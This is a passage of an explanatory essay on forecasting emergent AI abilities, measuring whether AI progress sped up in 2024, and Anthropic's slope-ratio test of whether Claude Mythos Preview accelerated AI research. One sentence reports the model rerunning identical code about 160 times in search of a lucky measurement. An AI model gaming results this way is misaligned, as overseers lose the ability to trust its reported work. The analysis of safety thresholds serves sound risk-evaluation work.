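Developers and regulators could prepare for a sharp improvement if they could predict it early enough from smaller models. Snell and colleagues tried to do this by training weak models further on examples of a task. The ability then appeared in weaker models than before, and more examples lowered the threshold further. They extrapolated back to almost no examples to estimate when models without the extra training would acquire the ability. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict the threshold using models that were still at or near chance and had been trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On two other tests, they needed models trained with about half. OpenAI has made forecasts across a thousandfold range of compute, but Snell and colleagues note that these were for tasks where the smaller models already did better than chance.

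Later work showed how often simple extrapolation fails. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 per cent. Of the other 28, some got worse with scale, some rose and fell, and some were noisy or had no trend, so not all of them showed sudden gains. The pattern for a task could also change with the set-up. One common-sense test had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another that trained models on some of the same text but asked the questions differently.

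Small models can also mislead when researchers have not tuned them properly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saw no scaling law for loss when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each model size. With 256 combinations they found an accurate one, even though they fitted it to models with only 4 to 34 million weights. An apparent break between small and large models could therefore mean only that the small ones were badly trained.

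In July 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence* still listed forecasting a threshold from small-scale results as an open problem. The best answer so far came in November, when van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave small models hints so that they no longer scored zero. In one version, the model sees a worked solution with some of the words hidden. In another, a stronger model that has seen the solution helps to choose each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. If showing half the solution helps as much as multiplying compute by 100, then a small model's score with half the solution is a rough estimate of what a model with 100 times the compute would score without it.

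The researchers fitted one formula to model size and hint level together, then set the hint to zero to forecast the accuracy of larger models. On GSM8K, they fitted it only to models with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute. These small models scored near zero without hints. The forecast was within 3 points of the target model's accuracy of 25.9 per cent, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, using hints cut the typical forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

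This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can predict emergent abilities from smaller models. But the main results leave out benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero. Van Adrichem and colleagues consider those trivial to predict and put them in an appendix, but these benchmarks would show whether the method forecasts abilities that don't appear. The larger models also already existed, so a forecast published before anyone had trained the target model would be a harder test.

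Another method gives the analyst many predictors to choose from, and choosing with hindsight can make its predictions look more accurate than they are. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's solution to read and measure how well it anticipates each token. They can do this in 80 ways, which allows 82,160 combinations of three. When they used hindsight to choose the best combination for ranking 18 models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the true one. When they chose it on some tasks and tested it on others, the correlation was 0.78, still far better than the 0.36 from ordinary loss. The same approach roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's later scores from early in its training, over an 18-fold range of compute.

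All three methods require someone to name the task in advance and supply either worked solutions or training examples. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that we probably do not know the full range of tasks language models can perform. If nobody has thought to test an ability, there is no benchmark to make easier and no expert solution to read.

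## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

The forecasts in the last section each concern a single task. A broader claim is that AI models as a whole began to improve faster in 2024. Testing it is much like dating an electoral realignment, because few models set a new record each year and the analyst has to choose what to measure and where to look for the break.

### Putting models on one scale

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), run by the research organisation Epoch AI, avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which resembles the item response theory that examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. Each model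 has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50 per cent on the easy one and model B scores 88, which puts B 2 units above A. On the hard one, B scores 27 per cent and model C scores 73, which puts C 2 units above B. C is therefore 4 units above A, although no benchmark tested both. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

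The formula gives the same predictions if we add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or stretch the whole scale and flatten the slopes to match. The scale's zero and unit are therefore set by convention, and the published index sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit does not use release dates, so it does not assume steady progress.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses almost the same formula for its time horizons but measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. It has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and each model typically attempts each one eight times. A model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success, and *β* determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer.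 With a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1, a model would complete 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

The human times are less reliable than they appear. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR used an expert's value for 29 per cent of the tasks because it had no valid timings for them. METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of error, and often puts that error at a factor of two in either direction.

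### One fitted break

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the frontier models, those that set a new record on release. They used a computer to choose the breakpoint. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio, the later rate of progress divided by the earlier one, exceeded a threshold such as 2.

Ho and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data. When they doubled the rate of progress for all models, with moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of cases that had none, and in up to 54 per cent under some conditions. Even if the method detected every real doubling, a 38 per cent false-positive rate would make a reported acceleration only about 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without one. Someone who started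 with even odds should then be about 72 per cent confident that a doubling had occurred. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

On the real data, the method placed the break in April 2024. The rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, which narrowly missed the threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration. That small gap hardly matters, and the method's false alarms are a more serious weakness. As with the election dates, a break found by searching also needs stronger evidence than one fixed beforehand.

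Epoch AI reports that progress on the published index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. This is essentially Ho and colleagues' finding in different units, not a second confirmation of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the scale that Ho and colleagues used and 20 points apart on the index, so the slopes on that scale convert to about 8 and 16 points a year.

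The earlier rate is also less certain than the later one. To measure it, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, though it warns against relying on values from before 2023. It gives GPT-3.5, from March 2022, a score of 119 with an interval from 104 to 122. That interval is wider than two years of progress at the earlier rate. The same analysis found a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons, but dated it to October 2024.

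### Eight curves

Two lines with a bend will always fit past data at least as well as one straight line, so a good fit is weak evidence of a break. A better test is whether the bend helps to predict models that the analyst left out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test on eight curves, listed here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

| Curve | What it implies |
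|---|---|
| One straight line | No acceleration |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A level jump, a slope change or both |
| A straight line with at most one bend | A slope change, or none |
| A line with a logarithmic term | Smooth, very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Smooth acceleration at a constant rate |
| Power law | Smooth acceleration |
| Exponential | Smooth acceleration that itself speeds up |
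| Hyperbola | Smooth acceleration to infinity at a finite date |

Reasoning models produce a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers trained these models with much more reinforcement learning than earlier models, a method in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

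Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation, a type of walk-forward test. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors in predicting later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated this. Before comparing the curves, Epoch chose errors over the following six months as its main measure. The first section's example of a workshop that doubles its output every year shows why predicting later data is a harder test than fitting existing data. A straight line fits the first four years' output of 2, 4, 8 and 16 chairs tolerably well, but it predicts 19 chairs in year five, when the workshop makes 32.

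The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a coding benchmark. On the first three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump (a level jump, in this report's terms) and then improved two to three times as fast as other models (a slope change).

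Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a developer who releases models more often can seem to make faster progress. Its general conclusions held in all four. It then left out individual models, or short stretches of the data, to see whether a different curve would fit best. On each of the three measures, several curves fit nearly as well as the best one, including some with no break. The study is good evidence that progress sped up relative to a single straight-line trend, but it doesn't show whether the change was abrupt or smooth.

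The comparison also favours the separate lines a little. Nobody could have drawn them in June 2024, before the first reasoning model came out, and using them to predict a later model's score requires knowing which type of model it will be. In the other direction, Epoch restricted all five smooth curves to acceleration, so the comparison could not have favoured a smooth slowdown.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. That might explain why progress there did not speed up. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break.

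### The date and the cause

A break in April 2024 is five months too early for reasoning models to have caused it. Scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 update suggest that something else had already changed. In that update, the frontier advances by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, but the 6 is an average over two very different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model of February 2024, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5. A year later GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scored 137.6. Progress in non-reasoning models therefore went from almost nothing to 11 points a year, which is closer to the reasoning models' rate of 14 than to the average of 6.

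GPT-4's score has an interval from 121 to 130, and if its true value is near the bottom, much of the contrast disappears. GPT-4 was also far ahead of its rivals, so any series that starts with it will show slow progress in the first year. An analyst who measured the old rate from GPT-4 to April 2024 would get 1.3 points a year and could report a tenfold acceleration. Including the uncertain scores from before 2023 would reduce the acceleration to twofold.

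Epoch does not draw a sharp line between reasoning models and other models either. Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computing power when answering, and trained them to reason at length. Models of the older type may also have benefited from some of these changes.

METR's series suggests a later change. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On these figures, most of the acceleration came in 2025. Yet Ho and colleagues cite METR's original time-horizon paper as finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four during 2024.

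| Analysis | Series | Date of change | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 38 benchmarks | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI | ECI | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | ECI from 2023 | September 2024 | about 2.3 |
| METR's original paper | Time horizon | 2024 | 1.75 |
| Epoch AI | Time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Greenblatt | Time horizon | 2025 | about 1.4 |

We should expect dates this far apart from a real but modest change in a series with so few points. Even with far more data, Hansen could date the change in American growth only to within 13 years by one method. The spread is a reason to doubt any explanation that depends on a particular month, but a weak reason to doubt that progress accelerated.

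### A bend in the scale

A more damaging possibility is that the models improved steadily and the apparent acceleration came from how progress was measured. METR's task set combines 66 short tasks with 157 longer ones and 5 research-engineering tasks. Small gains in reliability have a larger effect on long tasks, as they did on the ten-step problems in the last section. When models progressed from the short tasks to the long ones, their time horizons could have started growing faster even if their underlying skill did not. The ECI could also have shown a false acceleration if the benchmarks added around 2024 were unusually good at separating reasoning models from one another.

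The two series would then agree because they share a flaw. Ho and colleagues found that the capability scores explain 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. That is reassuring if both measure ability well, but it also means that one can't be used to independently check the other. The ECI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, which should correct for tests that distinguish more sharply between models, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve.

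Nguyen and Fithian found a distortion in the time horizons. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they do not discuss the 2024 break, but their result affects how to interpret it. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes. By the conversion that Ho and colleagues use, the best models reached about 8 minutes in June 2024, 30 minutes that September and 46 minutes that December. So the best models were probably in this easier range from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until about September 2024, and some of the growth in that period required less improvement than the same growth would have required later. Horizons did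 not grow more slowly afterwards, even though each doubling was harder, so the real acceleration may have been larger and later than METR's series suggests.

Other errors matter less for the trend than for individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for mistakes in the human task times. Some of these mistakes changed the horizons by a factor of more than two, but none changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length does. For example, if METR's stronger engineers tended to do the harder tasks, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this.

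### No natural unit

Even if scores were measured without error, a slope ratio would be meaningful only if a point represented the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. That upgrade added about 7 hours, more than all previous progress in AI combined, but it was about 1.3 doublings, compared with about 6 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Most people would find doublings the more sensible measure, but the data don't show that it is the correct one.

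The ECI has the same problem in a less obvious form, because the S-shaped curve determines how large a point is. If each point below 128, roughly the record in April 2024, represented twice as much real improvement as a point above it, progress would have been about 16 points a year before the break and 15 after it, so there would have been no acceleration.

An analyst could test whether the models changed or the scale is distorted by comparing when different developers sped up, provided each has enough models scoring above and below 128. If the scale is at fault, developers who reached 128 a year after the leaders should also have sped up a year after them. If the cause was a new training method that spread through the industry, they should have sped up at about the same time as the leaders, whatever their scores. The test would still not give the index a natural unit.

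### Mathematics, programming and reinforcement learning

Epoch's three accelerating measures consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks, whose answers a computer can check. Such tasks are well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately targeted them. Progress may not have accelerated as much in work that is harder to grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR recently asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are less capable at such work, but not how quickly they are improving. Measuring that would require giving the same tasks to models from several years.

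For now, the evidence supports the claim that AI progress sped up in mathematics and programming, but not that it sped up in general. Nardulli similarly thought that realignments were real in parts of the country but not general. An acceleration limited to mathematics and programming would still matter a great deal, particularly because AI research consists largely of programming.

The faster pace could also be temporary. A developer that starts by spending 1 per cent of its training compute on reinforcement learning can multiply that share by ten only twice. If the growing share drove the acceleration, progress should slow once the share can no longer grow, and 2024 would then mark the start of a drawn-out level jump.

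That slowdown had not appeared by the middle of 2026. The record ECI score rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at about the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This steady pace is evidence against both a temporary boost that was already fading and the steeper smooth curves in Epoch's comparison, which predict more progress each year than the last.

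### The latest figures and the changed tasks

Epoch's September 2026 trend implied a record score of about 168 for early November, with a 90 per cent interval from 164 to 174. A single score above that range would not establish another acceleration, because about one in twenty new frontier models should score that high by chance. Epoch also recalculates the whole index when it adds results, so later scores are not exactly comparable with September's forecast. GPT-5.2, for example, moved from 152.0 to 153.3 between two versions. One high score could be the start of a steeper trend, a small one-time jump or chance variation. As with the workshop in year five, we can tell which only from later models' scores.

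Some people already treat the pace since 2024 as the old baseline. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as a year earlier, as measured by Anthropic's own version of the index.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's public time horizons in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. We therefore can't simply add the new estimates to the end of the old series and conclude that progress accelerated again.

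METR had good reason to change the tasks, because the best models were completing most of the old ones. None took longer than 30 hours, and Cotra gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. A few tasks could change such a score a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because of a few research-engineering tasks on which the model did extremely well.

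New tasks can also create an apparent break. Suppose that horizons double every four months on both the old tasks and the new ones, but any given model's horizon is 1.5 times as long on the new ones. Over a year that includes the changeover, the best horizon would seem to grow twelvefold instead of eightfold, and the doubling time would seem to fall to about 3.3 months. This error is a one-time jump in level. If the new tasks favoured stronger models more than weaker ones, the error would be a lasting change in slope, which is harder to spot.

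The remedy is to test the same models on both sets of tasks and compare growth only within a set. METR did part of this when it revised its tasks in January 2026, but it did not retest models from before 2023 and used its old estimates for them instead (METR 2026). The doubling time for the whole period was 196 days with either set, although a straight line fitted the points slightly less well with the new one. This supports the long-run trend but is less help with the 2024 break, because the average over the whole period can stay the same even if the new tasks show slower growth early and faster growth later. To check for the break, METR would need to give the older models the new tasks too, and many of them would score close to zero.

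## Anthropic's test for acceleration at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic used a slope ratio as part of a safety decision. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners, for defensive work. The model's *System Card* (2026), which reports Anthropic's safety tests, also considers the danger that AI might speed up AI research.

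Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for the danger from automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, and wants the threshold to trigger early in such a loop.

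### Ruling acceleration out

The policy counts only acceleration that AI causes. A threshold based on the overall pace would also trigger if a company sped up by hiring more people, buying more computing power or improving its tools. Anthropic doesn't equate doubled productivity with doubled progress, since each extra unit of research effort tends to yield less than the one before.

The overall pace is still a useful place to start because it is easier to measure than the cause. Anthropic reasons that if progress has not sped up, then AI has not sped it up, and that if progress has sped up, someone needs to find out why. Anthropic needed a new test because its old ones had stopped working. It used to give models research tasks, and failure showed that a model lacked skills it would need to accelerate research. By April, recent models were beating the thresholds on almost all of these tasks.

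A steady trend is good evidence that the pace of progress has not doubled, but it is weak evidence that AI contributes little. Suppose that good ideas become harder to find, which would halve the pace, while help from AI doubles it. The pace would stay the same, and the test would not detect AI's contribution. Something like this may be happening. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic says that its use of recent models has been a key factor in maintaining its current rate of progress.

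### The slope ratio and its breakpoint

Anthropic measured the pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It works like the public index but adds benchmarks that the company does not publish. The April version used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The two datasets share few benchmarks and models, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

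Anthropic took the best score for each of its own models and kept only the models that had set a new record. It then fitted two joined straight lines, much as Ho and colleagues had done. Instead of searching for the best breakpoint, it tried three, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the slopes for two of the breakpoints, in points a year:

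| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The lower ratio, 28.8 divided by 15.5, is about 1.86, just under the doubling that Anthropic's policy gives as an example of dramatic acceleration. The higher ratio is more than twice the lower one. So whether progress had doubled depended on which model Anthropic treated as the break.

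The higher ratio is much less certain. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the second line covers two months and includes only one later model. If we measure the slope between the line's endpoints, an error of one point in Mythos Preview's score changes it by 6 points a year. If the line starts at Opus 4.5, which came about four and a half months before Mythos Preview, the same error changes the slope by less than 3. In June Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's best version a score of 158.9, with an interval from 156.2 to 162.8. Moving the score from one end of that interval to the other would change the two-month slope by about 40 points a year, although errors that affect both models equally would cancel out.

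The slope also depends on the date of the announcement. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have covered three months instead of two and been a third lower.

A one-time jump in level could also have produced ratios like these. Suppose progress continues at 15 points a year, but the newest model gets a one-off bonus of 6 points. The slope measured over the last four and a half months is then 31 points a year, or 2.1 times the old rate, and over the last two months it is 51, or 3.4 times, even though the underlying rate never changed. With only one model after the supposed break, Anthropic could not tell a jump in level from a change in slope, and it acknowledged not knowing whether the new slope would continue.

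Anthropic checked its result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reports that the ratio was relatively stable. But it also concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" when it changes the data or the method. The two statements are compatible if the bend kept appearing but its size changed, which is a weaker finding than a stable ratio.

The best check was a walk-forward test, in which Anthropic recalculated the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. If so, the bend at Mythos Preview would mean little. Key had a similar purpose when he tried his method on New Hampshire in 1932. But Anthropic does not report how many earlier models would have looked like breaks. That number would be valuable because Ho and colleagues' version of the method often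 gave false alarms.

Anthropic considers its choice of benchmarks the largest uncertainty. Most of them are too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depends on relatively few, and a different reasonable selection could raise or lower it. Anthropic used the benchmarks it normally tracks, which limits its freedom to pick favourable ones afterwards, but those benchmarks may measure the skills it is trying hardest to improve. The LessWrong post raises the related possibility that Anthropic optimizes its models more for its internal benchmarks than for public ones.

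### Whether AI caused the bend

Since the test had not ruled out an acceleration, Anthropic had to look for the cause. It gives four reasons for concluding that the bend did not reflect a doubling due to AI.

The most direct evidence is that Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to particular advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the models available at the time had not helped much. This evidence would be strong if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish. It did give external reviewers more information.

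Anthropic also points out that the slope measures past progress. Earlier models would have helped to build Mythos Preview, so even an acceleration caused by AI would be evidence of what those models can do, not of what Mythos Preview can do. This reasoning is correct, and anyone can check it, but it is not evidence that humans caused the bend. If weaker models had already doubled the pace of research, we should expect a stronger one to increase it further, making the threshold more of a concern.

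The third reason concerns the productivity of Anthropic's technical staff, who estimated on average in a survey that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The company argues that progress speeds up much less than this because testing ideas at scale also requires computing power. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity increase roughly ten times as large as the one its staff reported.

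If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' output, and a 40-fold increase in output doubles progress, then a fourfold increase raises it by only about 30 per cent. The LessWrong post cites a higher estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a fourfold speed-up of researchers' work would raise overall progress by about 75 per cent. On the same assumption, doubling progress would then take an increase in output of only about 5.6 times. Both estimates put Mythos Preview below the threshold, but the margin is much smaller on Greenblatt's than on Anthropic's. Anthropic does not publish the calculations that would let readers choose between them.

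The survey is weak evidence. According to the post, it was an informal, voluntary poll with 130 responses, and staff chose from fixed options after seeing 1.25 times given as an example. Anthropic doubts that quick answers to such a question are reliable.

Finally, Anthropic followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. In each case the contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a human had specified. The company admits to some selection bias, because it followed up claimed successes and might have missed contributions that nobody claimed. Outsiders can't check these cases either.

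So readers can fully assess only one of the four arguments, the one about timing. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is a reason for caution, although it concerns Anthropic's February report and Opus 4.6 rather than the slope test. Even after seeing unpublished material, METR did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

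The most important factor in Anthropic's decision, ahead of the slope ratio and these four reasons, was its staff's experience that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. In one failure the company describes, the model reran identical code about 160 times in search of a lucky measurement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

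### What the later models showed

A lasting acceleration should show up in later models, so their scores are a better test than any further analysis of the April data. The first of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, came only nine days after Mythos Preview. According to its system card, as quoted by a commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above this line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, so 5.8 points is about five months of progress.

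Opus 4.7 was not a strong test. It scored below Mythos Preview and so did not enter the slope calculation, and Mythos Preview had had little time to contribute to its development. The same applies to Claude Opus 4.8 in May, which Anthropic (2026) judged not to have advanced the frontier. Later models give a better indication:

| Model | Date (2026) | AECI score and interval | Anthropic's interpretation |
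|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | The old trend, shifted up |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | No further change in slope, but "not conclusive" |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 (158.2–169.0) | A one-time upward shift |

Anthropic released the first and third of these for general use as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, with more safeguards on the same underlying model.

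Mythos 5 was the first real test, because it set a new record. Anthropic reasoned that if Mythos Preview's gains were feeding into later models and compounding, Mythos 5 should have moved further from the old line. It was about as far above the line as Mythos Preview had been. Its score can also be compared with April's slopes. Over two months, 15.5 points a year implies a gain of 2.6 points, 28.8 implies 4.8, and 67.4 implies 11.2. Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points over Mythos Preview. This is strong evidence against the steepest slope. It also favours the old slope over the middle one, but less decisively, because their predictions are only about 2 points apart and each model's interval is more than 6 points wide.

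By September Anthropic was more confident, writing that the jump at Mythos Preview seemed to be "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward". In its September figures, Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 after about three months, a rate of around 10 points a year. So the steeper slope did not last, at least up to September, but the higher level did, which distinguishes the jump from a surge.

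The method stayed broadly the same between April and September, but the data changed. Anthropic adds benchmarks and recalculates every score for each report, so only scores from the same report are comparable. Between the June and September reports, Mythos 5's score fell from 161.3 to 159.5, a drop nearly as large as its lead over Mythos Preview had been. Opus 5's score fell from 162.1 in July to 160.7 in September. Anyone who compared July's score for Opus 5 with September's score for Mythos 5.1 would find no progress, whereas the September scores put Mythos 5.1 ahead by 1.3 points.

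In April Anthropic published slope ratios, but from June it instead reported how far each model was above the line for models before Mythos Preview. Updated ratios would have helped distinguish a single jump in level from a change in slope. The ratio would stay high after a change in slope, but if progress stayed at 13.6 points a year apart from a single jump of 5.8 points, the ratio measured from Opus 4.6 would fall from about 3.6 after two months to 2.3 after four and 1.7 after seven.

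The company was not entirely consistent about which models set records. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reported the model's score as the highest the company had ever measured, but left it out of the slope calculation because its lead over Mythos 5 was too small to be statistically meaningful. In September the company called Opus 5 "our previous frontier". Whether Opus 5 counts makes little difference here, because the two models' scores are so close. With so few models, though, a rule about which ones count could easily change the result in a closer case.

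### A larger model or a faster trend

Outsiders disagreed about the jump from the start. *Over eight months of progress in two* explored what would happen if the faster pace continued. It assumed a threefold speed-up, near the middle of Anthropic's range, and inferred that METR's time horizon might double every month instead of every three. At that rate, AI would complete tasks that take a person more than five years by the end of 2026. Its author stressed that this was hypothetical and thought the jump was probably an outlier. The exercise was useful, but it treated a possible change in level as a permanent change in slope, which the next models' AECI scores did not support.

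The post also discusses a simpler explanation, that Mythos Preview was a larger model trained with more computing power. Leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new class above Opus. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, drew the same conclusion because Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the old trend line. If most record-setting models had been one size, the first larger model might score well above their trend without any change in the pace of research. thezvi adds that Anthropic probably waited longer than usual before evaluating Mythos Preview, which would make its score look further ahead of schedule.

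The size explanation fits the evidence up to June well. It is also more compatible with Anthropic's own account than it might seem, since human researchers could have made the advances that allowed a larger model to work. But it fits the evidence from July less well. Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the old trend, by a margin similar to that of the Mythos models, and if size were the whole explanation, it should have been back on the old line. Perhaps Anthropic had learned to transfer the larger model's abilities to a smaller one, or the original advance was never mainly about size. We can't tell which from Anthropic's published scores.

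People who follow these reports have since started to treat the higher line as normal. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of the September system card, says the new model is right on the "Mythos-era trend". It also notes that Anthropic uses the score as a proxy both for whether the previous model accelerated research and for whether the new one will accelerate it much more. The score is a poor guide to the second because, as Anthropic pointed out in April, it reflects only what has already happened.

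The index could also miss an acceleration because it measures general ability, while the threshold concerns AI research. In August Anthropic published a risk report covering "Model 2", which it planned to use only internally. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, this model was just 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month's progress, yet it did much better than Mythos Preview on a test of its ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi suspects that Anthropic had not trained it in as many general skills. If so, a model that greatly speeds up research might hardly raise the index.

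METR's findings are broadly similar. In June it tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. In September it found that Mythos 5.1 was much better than Anthropic's public models at speeding up the training of a small language model, which it considered consistent with above-trend progress in some skills relevant to AI research. Mythos 5.1 still did worse than experts at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments.

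Anthropic's measures of its own work have also changed faster than its models' scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Lines merged per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. Lines of code are a crude measure of output, but a sharp rise in them alongside a return to the old AECI slope supports Anthropic's argument that productivity does not translate directly into progress. This pattern is equally compatible with the possibility that progress would have slowed without AI.

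METR's October finding that the pace of progress on the AECI had roughly doubled in a year is the hardest evidence to reconcile with a single jump. If the underlying pace is 13.6 points a year, a jump of 5.8 points raises progress over a full year by only 43 per cent, but over six months by 85 per cent, which is close to a doubling. One jump could therefore explain METR's result if METR measured the recent pace over about half a year, but not if the doubling holds over a whole year.

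## The sharp left turn

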